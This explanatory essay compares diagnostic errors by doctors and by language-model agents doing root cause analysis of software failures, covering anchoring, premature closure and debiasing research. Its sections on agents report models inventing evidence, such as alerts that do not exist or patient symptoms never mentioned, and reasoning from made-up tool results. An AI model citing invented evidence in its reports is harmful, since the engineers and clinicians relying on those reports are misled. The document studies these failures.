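A misleading idea can also come from an earlier patient. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues tested this in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) with 36 residents in Rotterdam, half in their first year and half in their second. The residents first judged whether the diagnoses in six cases were right, then quickly diagnosed eight new cases. Four of the new cases resembled an earlier one but had a different cause.

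Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalike cases and 2.19 on the others. They also gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often when they had recently seen it. Health Imaging, a trade publication, quotes the researchers as saying that a single earlier case was enough to have this effect. The residents then went through the lookalike cases again, reviewing the findings systematically, and the second-years' score rose to 2.03. Some of that gain may have come from having a second try.

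First-year residents showed the opposite pattern. They scored 2.03 on the lookalike cases and 1.42 on the others. The researchers think the bias depends on experience, because more experienced doctors rely more on quick recognition. That is plausible, but two opposite results from groups of 18 are weak evidence. Staal and colleagues, including Mamede, later used the same method with their 117 residents and found no significant bias.

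Reading about a disease may lead doctors to misdiagnose cases that look like it. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia article about one of two diseases. Six hours later, they diagnosed cases in what seemed to be an unrelated study. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 0.56 out of 1 on cases that looked like the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that looked like the other one.

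Ly found a similar tendency in the veterans' hospitals. After doctors had a patient with a clot in the lung, they tested later patients for clots more often. More testing isn't necessarily a mistake. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes an editorial on the Rotterdam experiment in which two Boston doctors noted that nobody had shown how to tell when a useful shortcut becomes a bias. They also warned that systematic review takes time, so doctors have to be selective about using it.

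### Could an incident file mislead an agent?

The residents who read Wikipedia are the closest human parallel to Claude reading its incident file. The file might have a similar effect on Claude, but this is only an inference, and Anthropic has not published a test of it. A language model also doesn't remember cases the way a doctor does, and engineers can tell it to check every old explanation against new data.

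Language models can also be sensitive to what they read first. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine models 1,050 medical cases one finding at a time and let each model decide when to answer. Rearranging the early findings changed the outcome in 29 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some of this is probably general instability, since the models' next response often changed even when the researchers added text with no new information. In a more specific test, the researchers inserted a misleading finding early in 318 cases. A strongly misleading finding reduced accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than a weakly misleading one.

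Past cases can also sway a model. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to rule on refund requests, including one from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund six times out of six when it was shown three similar requests marked as denied. When the researchers changed those three marks to "approved", it granted the refund every time. The largest Claude and GPT models showed no tendency to copy past decisions, but the facts of the old cases still influenced them. For example, after reading about guests with no water at all, a model may treat ten minutes of hot water as a minor problem.

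The closest test on real failures, rather than refunds, had mixed results. *KRCA* (2026) tested a diagnostic system on 300 failures at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The system's first choice of the faulty service was right in 88 per cent of cases when it could look up well-matched past failures, 81 per cent when it had no past failures to consult, and 78 per cent when it used a cruder search that often returned poor matches. The paper says that the poor matches misled the model, but the gap between 78 and 81 per cent is only nine failures, which could be chance. The benefit of good matches is clearer, and it makes sense because failures recur. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) cites a finding that 36.2 per cent of incidents with written troubleshooting guides happen at least twice.

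Engineers at Meta came to a similar view from experience. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that investigates failures in the company's systems. They warn that a full report of an old incident can "bias it toward a previous cause". Diviner therefore gets a short summary that includes the symptoms, the cause and the evidence that distinguished that cause from others. The agent may use an old case to suggest a hypothesis or a test, but only evidence from the current failure can support its conclusion. The engineers did not measure how much this rule helps by itself.

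Researchers could adapt the Rotterdam experiment to find out. They would ask an agent to diagnose failures that look like an earlier incident but have a different cause, sometimes with that incident in its file and sometimes without, and count how often it names the old cause. They would also need to include failures where the old cause has returned, because a file that occasionally misleads an agent may still help more often than it hurts.

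## Reasoning failures in 48,000 simulated software faults

Language models write out their reasoning as they work, which leaves a fuller record than Al Essa and colleagues had when they inferred students' reasoning from the time spent on each screen. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) collected such records from 48,000 diagnoses by six models, labelled the mistakes in a sample of the records, and examined which mistakes were associated with wrong answers.

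All six models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The researchers chose them because companies may not want to send records of their systems to an outside provider. The smallest was Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest was Command R+, with 104 billion. The others were Llama 3.3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen 3. All six came out in 2024 or 2025 and were small or old by late 2026.

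### What the models had to work with

The faults came from two demonstration applications, MicroSS and an online shop called Online Boutique. Each consists of many small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. The faults are hard to find because a problem in one service often causes errors in another, several steps away. Earlier researchers had broken parts of the applications on purpose, for example by overloading a processor, so they knew the cause of every failure. Riddell and colleagues took 300 of these faults and ran each one many times with different models and formats.

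The researchers turned the raw telemetry into alerts, short notes that something unusual had happened, before giving it to the models. For each measurement, such as memory use, they calculated the mean and the standard deviation (how much the values usually vary). Any value more than three standard deviations from the mean became an alert. A second program picked out calls between services that were unusually slow or returned unusual status codes. From the logs, the researchers kept errors and rare messages, and only the first of many similar ones. The models received the alerts as a list, sorted either by time or by the component that reported each one.

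The model also needed a map of how each application's components depend on one another, which the researchers built by hand from the application's documentation and configuration files. For the online shop whose payments failed, the map would show that the payment program calls the database, and which machine each runs on.

In the simplest set-up, the model got the alerts and the whole map as text and answered in a single pass. The other two set-ups were agents that got the alerts but had to explore the map with six tools, including one that lists a component's neighbours and one that finds every route between two components. The ReAct (reasoning and acting) agent reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and reasons again. The Plan-and-Execute agent writes a plan, then works through it and revises it along the way.

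Every run had to end with three hypotheses ranked by likelihood. A hypothesis counted as correct only if it named both the right component and the right kind of fault.

### How often they were right

The most accurate model overall was the larger Qwen 3, with 32 billion parameters:

| | MicroSS | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|
| Faults tested | 152 | 148 |
| Components on the map | 24 | 60 |
| Kinds of fault | 5 | 15 |
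| Correct fault in top three, single pass | 36% | 7% |
| Correct fault in top three, ReAct | 35% | 9% |
| Correct fault in top three, Plan-and-Execute | 30% | 6% |
| Correct fault in top three, random guessing | 6% | 0.4% |
| Correct first choice, best set-up | 31% | 3.5% |

The model did much better than chance, but its first choice was wrong more than two-thirds of the time on the easier application and almost every time on the harder one.

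Working as an agent hardly helped the larger Qwen, and it could make a smaller model much worse. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen had the correct fault in its top three in 34 per cent of MicroSS cases in a single pass, but in only 3 per cent with Plan-and-Execute. Most of its Plan-and-Execute runs broke down, for instance because they ran out of steps. Agents were sometimes better at describing how a fault could have spread. With Llama 3.3, the share of MicroSS cases with at least one route that existed on the map rose from 61 per cent in a single pass to 78 per cent with Plan-and-Execute, though the fault did not necessarily take that route.

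More evidence didn't always help. Leaving out the alerts about calls between services usually raised accuracy, by up to 6 or 7 percentage points. These numerous, noisy alerts drew the models' attention to which service had called which and away from other links, such as two services sharing a machine. But leaving out the measurements typically made the models 7 to 15 points worse at finding the faulty component.

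### Sixteen kinds of mistake

To find out what was going wrong, Riddell and colleagues read 30 runs and listed the mistakes they saw. They refined the list over seven more rounds of 20 runs each, in which a person and a language model both labelled the mistakes. They ended up with 16 kinds, then had GPT-5, which was not one of the models in the test, label 3,073 runs. These are eight of the 16, with examples adapted from GPT-5's instructions:

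| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented evidence | The model cites a disk alert that isn't in the list |
| Insufficient evidence | The alerts are real but too vague to support the claim |
| Wrong order of events | The model blames a data save at 12:20 for memory problems that began at 12:15 |
| Blaming the observer | A web service logs an error in another service, and the model blames the web service |
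| Arbitrary choice of evidence | The model investigates one copy of the login service although another had the same alerts earlier |
| Anchoring | The model blames high memory use and never considers the network or the disk, despite relevant alerts |
| Failure to update | A tool shows that the cache is healthy, but the final answer still blames the cache |
| Stalled repetition | Several replies in a row begin with the same plan and add little |

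What Riddell and colleagues call anchoring is closer to what doctors call premature closure.

GPT-5 found about five kinds of mistake in the average run. The most common were invented evidence and insufficient evidence, according to the University of Waterloo's project summary, *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*.

### Which mistakes go with wrong answers

Riddell and colleagues studied runs that ended in the right answer as well as failures, whereas Graber, Franklin and Gordon studied only failures. For each mistake, Riddell's team compared p₁, the share of correct answers among runs with the mistake, to p₀, the share among runs without it. The risk difference is p₁ − p₀ and the relative risk is p₁ / p₀.

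Suppose that 20 of 100 runs with anchoring are correct, compared with 50 of 100 runs without it. The risk difference is −30 percentage points and the relative risk is 0.4, so a run with anchoring is 60 per cent less likely to be correct. Both numbers are useful because the same risk difference can correspond to very different relative risks. A fall from 90 to 75 per cent and a fall from 16 to 1 per cent both have a risk difference of −15 points, but their relative risks are 0.83 and 0.06.

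Four mistakes were most clearly linked to wrong answers: anchoring, stalled repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 points in correctness and a relative risk below 0.55 for a correct answer.

This is an association, and the invented numbers above could arise even if anchoring did no harm. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of easy faults right and 10 per cent of hard ones, whether or not it anchors. It anchors on 20 of 100 easy faults and on 80 of 100 hard ones. The 100 runs with anchoring then include 12 correct answers on easy faults and 8 on hard ones, 20 in all. The 100 runs without it include 48 and 2, 50 in all. The risk difference is still −30 points, but only because the model anchors more often on hard faults, which it usually gets wrong anyway.

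Something like this could have happened in the real data. Online Boutique was much harder than MicroSS. Llama 3.2 and Command R+ anchored more often than the Qwen models and were less accurate than the larger Qwen. The researchers compare the risk differences between set-ups but don't discuss them separately for each model, so weaker models may account for some of the link.

Some of the other correlations would make no sense as cause and effect. Under ReAct, runs in which the model treated made-up tool results as real were about one and a half times as likely to be correct as other runs. Runs in which the model blamed the observer were also more likely to be correct. Riddell and colleagues think this second result arises because the model must give three hypotheses. A model that is confident in one good answer has to add two weak ones, and GPT-5 marks the mistakes in those.

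Hindsight may have biased the labels, as it may have biased Graber's reviewers. GPT-5 was instructed not to mark a mistake merely because a model disagreed with the correct answer, so it apparently had that answer. Two authors checked 30 of the 3,073 labelled runs and report an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They don't make clear whether the score compares them with GPT-5 or with each other. A sample of 30 would also contain few examples of the rarer mistakes.

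Still, some of these mistakes plausibly do harm. An agent that ignores a tool result showing that the cache is healthy will wrongly blame the cache. The best test would be to make one kind of mistake less common, for example by changing the agent's instructions, and see whether accuracy improves on the same faults.

### Oral examinations for clinical models

In a viva voce, or oral examination, an examiner introduces a patient in a sentence or two and the medical student has to ask for everything else. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six models this way on 934 cases adapted from published case reports. Each model asked the patient questions, requested physical examinations and gave a provisional diagnosis. It then ordered tests and gave a final diagnosis, but could not go back to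 ask more questions. At each stage it could list up to five diagnoses and had to give its confidence in each.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named exactly the right disease as its first choice in 35 per cent of cases in the oral examination, and in 69 per cent when it received the whole case at once. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to gather information. That is probably partly true, but the scoring widens the gap, because a diagnosis in the oral examination counted only if the model had also ordered a relevant test. This rule didn't apply when the model received the whole case.

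The researchers then had a language model sort the failures by type. It put 348 under inappropriate hypotheses, 291 under premature closure, 90 under inadequate investigation and 9 under errors in disease codes. The first two groups made up about 87 per cent of the failures. The counts are rough, and the paper has the letter X where the number of cases sorted should be.

One of the premature closures involved a 28-year-old man with severe pain in his upper abdomen. The model gave pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) a confidence of 0.7 and a peptic ulcer 0.2. Blood tests confirmed pancreatitis, so the model raised its confidence to 1.0 and stopped. But an ulcer had caused the pancreatitis by narrowing the bowel where the pancreas drains. The model's mistake was to treat the two diagnoses as alternatives. An engineer who rolls back the payment program without asking why there were so few connections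 makes a similar mistake.

In one case of inappropriate hypotheses, a baby was feeding poorly and having trouble breathing, and the model proposed heart failure from the start. Her heart sounded normal and her liver wasn't enlarged, which both count against heart failure, and her lungs crackled. The model still scored heart failure at 0.7 and pneumonia at 0.1.

The case of a 63-year-old man with a drooping face and shifting numbness shows that the groups overlap. The model gave a brainstem stroke a confidence of 0.7 and listed MRI as the ideal scan, but it ordered only a CT, which detects about 41 per cent of strokes in that part of the brain. When the CT showed no new stroke, the model changed its diagnosis to a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply, but the man had in fact had a stroke. Assuming that CT never shows a stroke that isn't there, Bayes' rule puts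 the chance of a stroke after the clear scan at 0.7 × 0.59 / (0.7 × 0.59 + 0.3), or 58 per cent. Chiu and colleagues classify the case as inadequate investigation, but the model also stopped too early.

The models also tended to become more confident in any diagnosis they kept after the tests, whether or not it was right. The researchers compare this to confirmation bias.

Both studies suggest that models often go wrong by settling on an explanation too soon, but their numbers aren't comparable, because Chiu and colleagues sorted only failures.

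### How newer models do

Models have improved a great deal since then. *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, from August 2026, includes tests of four newer models on OpenRCA, the collection that supplied the Online Boutique faults. The models ran inside general-purpose coding agents, and their first answer was right this often:

| Model and coding agent | Correct first answer |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 in Codex | 46.1% |
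| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 in Codex | 20.2% |

The best model in the Riddell study correctly diagnosed 3.5 per cent of the Online Boutique faults with its first answer. OpenRCA is a different test, though, because it also covers other systems, and the newer models had to find the evidence in raw telemetry instead of receiving a list of alerts.

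Results depend on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.5 scored only 31.8 per cent in an older agent built specially for OpenRCA, while DeepSeek-V4 did better in that agent than in Codex. When the researchers added a harness that learns from earlier diagnoses of the same system, the four models' average score on two collections of faults rose from 36 to 59 per cent.

Accuracy also depends on what the model has to identify. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked agents only which service was at fault, and Sonnet 4.6 was right in 90 per cent of 500 cases. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know whether the model had to name the service, the kind of fault or both.

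In this newer study, agents failed in familiar ways. They overlooked evidence, misread it or drew conclusions it didn't support, and unsuccessful runs often repeated shallow queries or drifted to unrelated services. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service but never looked at its measurements, then went back to the service with the symptoms and blamed that instead. The mix of failures differed less between two models in the same harness than between harnesses, which suggests that some of these failures come from the harness.

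Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The research group Epoch AI tried those two and four others on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. This resembles premature closure, but it is only indirect evidence about troubleshooting.

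### Mistakes people make and mistakes they don't

Human engineers make some of the same mistakes as the models. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* describes an engineer at a large cloud company who, while investigating a slow service, saw the number of active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that repairing the database hadn't helped. The cause was a program elsewhere whose processor use had jumped from 1.6 to 98 per cent.

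An agent in the same paper made almost the same mistake. While investigating delays in a telecoms system, it blamed network errors because their count had jumped the most. But this count always swings widely when the system is busy. An overloaded processor had caused the delays, and its measurements had changed less in absolute terms. Both the engineer and the agent picked the most striking change without considering how often it happens when something else is wrong. The engineer wrote down the lesson and, six days later, quickly found the cause of a similar failure.

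Models sometimes make up a test result and then reason from it. Doctors rarely do this, though a tired doctor may misremember a result or read the wrong patient's notes. In the published transcript of the stroke case, the model sums up the patient's symptoms before giving its provisional diagnosis. It lists a severe headache, which the patient never mentioned, and signs of poor coordination, although the examination had just found his coordination normal. It also writes that he has no loss of feeling in his limbs, although the examination had found that he did. Chiu and colleagues don't comment on these errors, and none of their four groups covers invented evidence.

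Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, allowed for both kinds of error. They gave GPT-5.2 193 questions from a British examination for doctors, three times each in its fast mode and its slower reasoning mode. Two reviewers assigned each wrong answer to one of 15 types. Ten are biases like those found in people, such as anchoring, and five are hallucinations, in which the model makes something up, contradicts the question or reasons incoherently. The fast mode got 94.8 per cent of answers right, and its errors were mostly availability bias or misreadings of the question. The reasoning mode got 97.2 per cent right, and a larger share of its errors were faulty chains of reasoning. With only 30 errors in one mode and 16 in the other, the difference could be chance. The questions also supplied all the facts, so a high score is weak evidence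 that the model would investigate well.

Newer models still make things up, some far more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. It reports a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Guessing a fact from memory isn't the same as inventing a log entry, and an agent that can look things up has less need to guess.

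Invented evidence is easy to catch. If a model cites a disk alert at 12:05, the harness can search the list of alerts for it, and can just as easily check whether a claimed cause came after its effect. Premature closure is harder to detect automatically because every alert the model cites may be real, and someone has to think of the explanation it left out.

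## Warning doctors and AI agents about their biases

If an agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation, the easiest remedy to try is a warning. An engineer can add a paragraph about this bias, known as premature closure, to the agent's instructions in a few minutes. Some medical teachers similarly teach doctors about common biases and how to resist them. Researchers have tested both kinds of warning, with mostly disappointing results.

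### Two new prompts for Claude Sonnet 4

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran five models on all 335 failures in OpenRCA, for a total of 1,675 runs. A diagnosis counted as fully correct only if it named the faulty component, the time the fault began and the reason for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of fully correct diagnoses, at 12.5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest, at 3.9 per cent.

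Each run used a pair of agents. A Controller reasoned about the failure and wrote instructions in ordinary language. An Executor turned them into code, ran it on the telemetry and sent back a summary. To find out what went wrong, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 answer yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the agent had skipped a relevant component, and checked its classifications themselves. These were the most common mistakes in reasoning and analysis:

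| Mistake | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Misread what the data meant | 71% |
| Skipped a relevant measurement or component | 64% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 40% |
| Wrote code that failed | 27% |
| Relied on only one kind of telemetry | 27% |
| Looked at the wrong period | 23% |
| Did not check a finding against another source | 19% |

The first two mistakes appeared in more than half of every model's runs. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents' shared design caused them, rather than any one model. But they tested only one design, and five language models could easily share a weakness unrelated to that design. GPT-5.5 later did much better in an agent built for OpenRCA, probably the same one, which suggests that a better model helps too.

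The researchers then tried two new prompts on 70 failures at a bank, using Claude Sonnet 4 because it had the most room to improve. One prompt made the Controller write down a hypothesis for each type of measurement, such as memory or network traffic. The other described the common mistakes and told the agent to avoid them, for example by not accepting the first anomaly as the cause.

The first prompt widened the agent's search to include memory use, which it had previously ignored, but the agent misread the data about as often as before. With the second prompt, the agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning but still misread the data in the same kinds of ways.

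Kim and colleagues report that neither prompt meaningfully improved diagnosis, but they give no accuracy figures. Claude Sonnet 4 had originally solved 4.4 per cent of the bank's failures, which would be about three out of 70. Even if a prompt had doubled that to about six, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment could have missed a useful improvement in accuracy. The finding about misreadings is more convincing, because misreadings were so common that a large drop would have been obvious.

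Changing what the two agents sent each other worked better. The Executor now sent back its code and full output, including error messages, and the Controller shared its full analysis. Communication failures, such as the Executor writing code for a different question from the one the Controller had asked, fell by about 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 for GPT-5 mini. Runs also took 22 per cent less time. But in the three models with reported numbers, correct diagnoses rose only from three to eight, out of about 120 runs. This is weak evidence that redesigning an agent improves its diagnoses more than rewriting its prompt does.

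### The case for teaching doctors about bias

Doctors have argued about such warnings for longer. Pat Croskerry, of Dalhousie University in Canada, is the best-known advocate of teaching doctors about bias. *Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) starts from the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and analytical. Doctors rely mostly on intuition, and it usually serves them well. But it works largely outside their awareness, so they seldom catch its mistakes. Croskerry and his co-authors want doctors to learn when intuition is likely to fail, so they can stop and reason the case through.

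In one of their examples, a 55-year-old man came to a walk-in clinic near closing time after four days of constipation. He also had lower back pain and tingling in his legs. The doctor prescribed a stronger laxative. That night the man couldn't urinate, and an emergency doctor suspected cauda equina syndrome, in which something presses on the nerves at the base of the spine. Surgeons operated immediately and he recovered, but a longer delay could have left him needing a catheter for life.

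The first doctor had probably learned that back pain with tingling legs can mean a trapped nerve. If so, more medical knowledge would not have helped, because the doctor wasn't using what they already knew. Constipation explained the main complaint, and nothing prompted the doctor to ask what it left unexplained. In Graber, Franklin and Gordon's review of 100 errors, most of the doctors also knew enough to get the diagnosis right.

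In another case, a psychiatric hospital sent a 19-year-old woman to an emergency department to rule out pneumonia. She was breathing fast, which staff had put down to anxiety. Her chest X-ray showed no pneumonia, so the doctors cleared her to go back. She collapsed while waiting and died from blood clots in her lungs. The doctors were right that she didn't have pneumonia, but they needed to find out why she was breathing fast.

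Croskerry and his co-authors admit there is little direct evidence of how often bias causes diagnostic errors, and that nobody can tell from these two cases how the doctors were thinking. They also doubt that a single training session would be enough. In *Cognitive debiasing 2* (2013), they explain that doctors who know about biases may believe only other people have them. Even a doctor who suspects a bias may be unable to abandon the first judgement.

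They therefore recommend changing how doctors work as well as what they learn. Some emergency doctors don't read the nurse's note until they have examined the patient, which would prevent the problem that Ly, Shekelle and Song looked for in the veterans' hospitals. Croskerry and colleagues also recommend forcing functions, which make an error difficult or impossible. A hospital that removes concentrated potassium from its wards, for example, no longer depends on nurses remembering how dangerous it is. A cognitive forcing strategy is a weaker version that the doctor has to apply, such as always ruling out the worst possibility first.

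### The case that doctors lack the right knowledge

Geoff Norman, Henk Schmidt and Sílvia Mamede, who study how doctors reason, think that errors come largely from gaps in medical knowledge. (Mamede is also a co-author of Croskerry's two articles.) They say doctors particularly need to know which findings distinguish a disease from similar ones. A doctor who knows those findings well is likely to notice them, even if a recent case or a misleading clue has brought the wrong disease to mind.

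Some researchers doubt that bias is the main cause of diagnostic errors. More experienced trainees usually make fewer errors, which suggests that knowledge matters. Telling doctors to be careful and thorough has generally made them no more accurate than telling them to be quick, which suggests that hasty intuition isn't the main cause either. Reviews of past errors are unreliable evidence of bias, because experts disagree about which biases were present in a case and find about twice as many if they learn that the diagnosis was wrong.

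Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, applies this argument to the experiment in which an early clue misled medical students. The students couldn't know that researchers had planted the clue, so they were right to treat it as evidence. A program that only applied Bayes' rule would also raise the probability of the disease the clue suggested. Norman argues that changing your mind in response to relevant information isn't a bias.

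Missing knowledge could look like bias, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, before considering the old prostate cancer, a well-informed student thinks the lawyer is 12 times as likely to have cirrhosis as a recurrence. A history of cancer is four times as likely if the cancer has returned as if he has cirrhosis, so the student still thinks cirrhosis is three times as likely. Another student doesn't know how strongly spider naevi point to liver disease and starts out thinking cirrhosis is only twice as likely, so the same clue leads that student to think a recurrence is twice as likely as cirrhosis. Both students reasoned correctly from what they knew, but an observer might say the second had anchored on the cancer.

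Norman's argument doesn't fully explain the experiment, since students also read faster after an early clue, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to hurry. But ignorance might also contribute to the faster reading, because a student who doesn't know that spider naevi matter has little reason to dwell on them.

### Trials of bias training

If Croskerry is right, doctors who learn about biases should make fewer errors. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, including Norman, tested this with 191 final-year medical students in Canada (*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, 2014). In a 90-minute seminar, 145 students learned about availability bias and the tendency to stop looking after finding one abnormality, and practised countering both on sample cases. The other 46 had that time for private study.

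More than three weeks later, all the students took a test. Two of its cases had a second diagnosis to find, such as an irregular heart rhythm in a patient who was also having a heart attack. Another two had only one diagnosis and were included to check whether the training made students search too much. In the last two, the right answer was an uncommon disease that resembled a common one.

| | Trained | Not trained |
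|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Identified the uncommon disease | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. However, the researchers didn't assign students at random, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 20 percentage points. The results make a large benefit from one seminar unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one. The results also contradict Croskerry and colleagues less than the paper's title suggests, since they never expected one session to be enough.

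One study found no clear benefit from reminding doctors about bias during a diagnosis, though this might still work better than a seminar weeks earlier. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors and students a checklist called SLOW. After each of ten online cases designed to trigger a bias, they had to answer whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. On average, they got 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 in a group without the checklist, a difference that could easily be chance. They also didn't take significantly longer, so the checklist may not have slowed them down.

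About three-quarters of the people who started the experiment dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. In separate interviews, O'Sullivan and Schofield asked 20 doctors and students to think aloud as they worked through the cases, most of them with the checklist. Those who used the checklist liked it and felt it made them more accurate and thoughtful. Their approval, like Claude Sonnet 4's acknowledgement of its warnings, was a poor guide to whether the answers improved.

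Some trials have found a benefit from teaching clinicians about biases. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about biases to improve their diagnosis of bipolar disorder in children. They made fewer errors on written cases than professionals who did not get the training.

Teaching medical students about cognitive biases has had mixed results. Thompson, Bujalka and colleagues found only five studies of such teaching for health students (*Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, 2023). Two of them, both by Chew and colleagues in Malaysia, tested a checklist of questions about threats to life, other explanations, the evidence and the doctor's own state of mind. In the first, the 21 students who learned the checklist averaged 18.5 marks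 and the 19 who didn't averaged 12.5. However, that test gave marks for naming a second, more serious diagnosis, which is almost exactly what the checklist is designed to prompt. In the second study, with 88 students and a different test, the two groups' typical scores were 18.65 and 18.15 out of 30, which was not a significant difference.

Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, calls the evidence on teaching doctors about their biases mixed but says it tends to show a benefit "over a variety of outcome measures". Norman sees little evidence that learning to recognise biases reduces errors. They disagree partly because they count different things as success. Ginsburg gave a 30-minute lecture to 14 new residents. Five said they knew a good deal about biases beforehand, and 12 said so afterwards. All 14 said they were likely to change how they worked. Ginsburg did not test whether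 their diagnoses improved, so the lecture may have taught them about bias without making them less prone to it.

### Reflecting on the case itself

In Mamede's alternative, deliberate reflection, doctors focus on the patient instead of on their own thinking. After making a first diagnosis, the doctor goes back to the case and lists the findings that support the diagnosis, those that count against it, and those that would be expected with it but are absent. The doctor then does the same for other possible diagnoses and decides which is most likely.

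Reflection seemed to help the second-year residents in the Rotterdam experiment, who averaged 2.03 out of 4 on the lookalike cases after reflecting. Saposnik and colleagues later reported 2.03 as an odds ratio, which would mean that reflection doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. The two numbers are identical, so they probably mistook the average score for an odds ratio.

*Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) found that guided reflection and cognitive forcing both consistently helped. This seems to conflict with the trials of bias training, but a prompt to reflect on the current case is different from a lesson weeks earlier. Doctors in a busy clinic also have to realise for themselves that a case needs a second look, whereas in most experiments the researchers decide.

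*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues, 2022) combined trials of tools that people use while making a diagnosis, including checklists and guided reflection. The researchers began with 29 studies of 2,732 people. The results varied widely, so they removed three studies in which participants had practised with the tool first. In the other 26, the tools improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a tool would do better than about 58 per cent of people without one. The researchers couldn't identify any type of tool or user for which the benefit was larger.

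### "Immunising" doctors with knowledge

In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tested whether knowledge can protect doctors from bias later, when nobody is prompting them to reflect. The participants were 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. Each spent two hours on cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea, assigned at random. They listed the evidence for and against each possible disease, picked out the findings that distinguish the diseases, and compared their answers with experts' tables.

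A week later, each resident saw a case of either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. All of them then diagnosed the same six cases, three that looked like hepatitis and three that looked like inflammatory bowel disease, but all six had other causes. A resident who had just seen hepatitis therefore had a misleading recent example for the jaundice cases but not for the diarrhoea cases.

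Mamede and colleagues call residents "immunised" if they had studied the group of diseases that included their misleading example. But the other residents had studied too, just not that group. The results are easier to follow when sorted by what the residents had studied. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1:

| | Had just seen a lookalike | Had not seen a lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
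| Had studied the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Without a misleading example, studying the diseases made little difference, and the gap between 0.41 and 0.36 could be chance. After a misleading example, residents who had studied the diseases did much better (0.40 compared to 0.24) and were half as likely to give the misleading example's diagnosis.

All the residents had practised the same careful method. If the method itself had protected them, those who practised it on jaundice should have been protected on diarrhoea cases too. They weren't, so the protection probably came from what they had learned about particular diseases, which supports the knowledge side. But the misleading example still seems to have caused errors among residents who hadn't studied the relevant diseases, so bias was a real problem that knowledge of those diseases helped to prevent.

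Even the protected residents scored only 0.40. The experiment also doesn't show whether the protection lasts beyond a week or whether experienced doctors would benefit. The written cases contained all the necessary facts, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to decide what to look for, and a wrong first guess can do more damage.

### What an agent might not know

The two sides would give agent designers different advice. If Croskerry is right, the agent may have the knowledge it needs but fail to use it. The OpenRCA agents, for example, had a list of components and types of measurement in their prompts, yet often ignored whole categories. A warning relies on the agent to change its own behaviour, whereas a forcing function in the harness could reject any diagnosis until the agent had checked the processor, memory, disk and network. The prompt that demanded explicit hypotheses was a weak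 version of this, and it widened the search.

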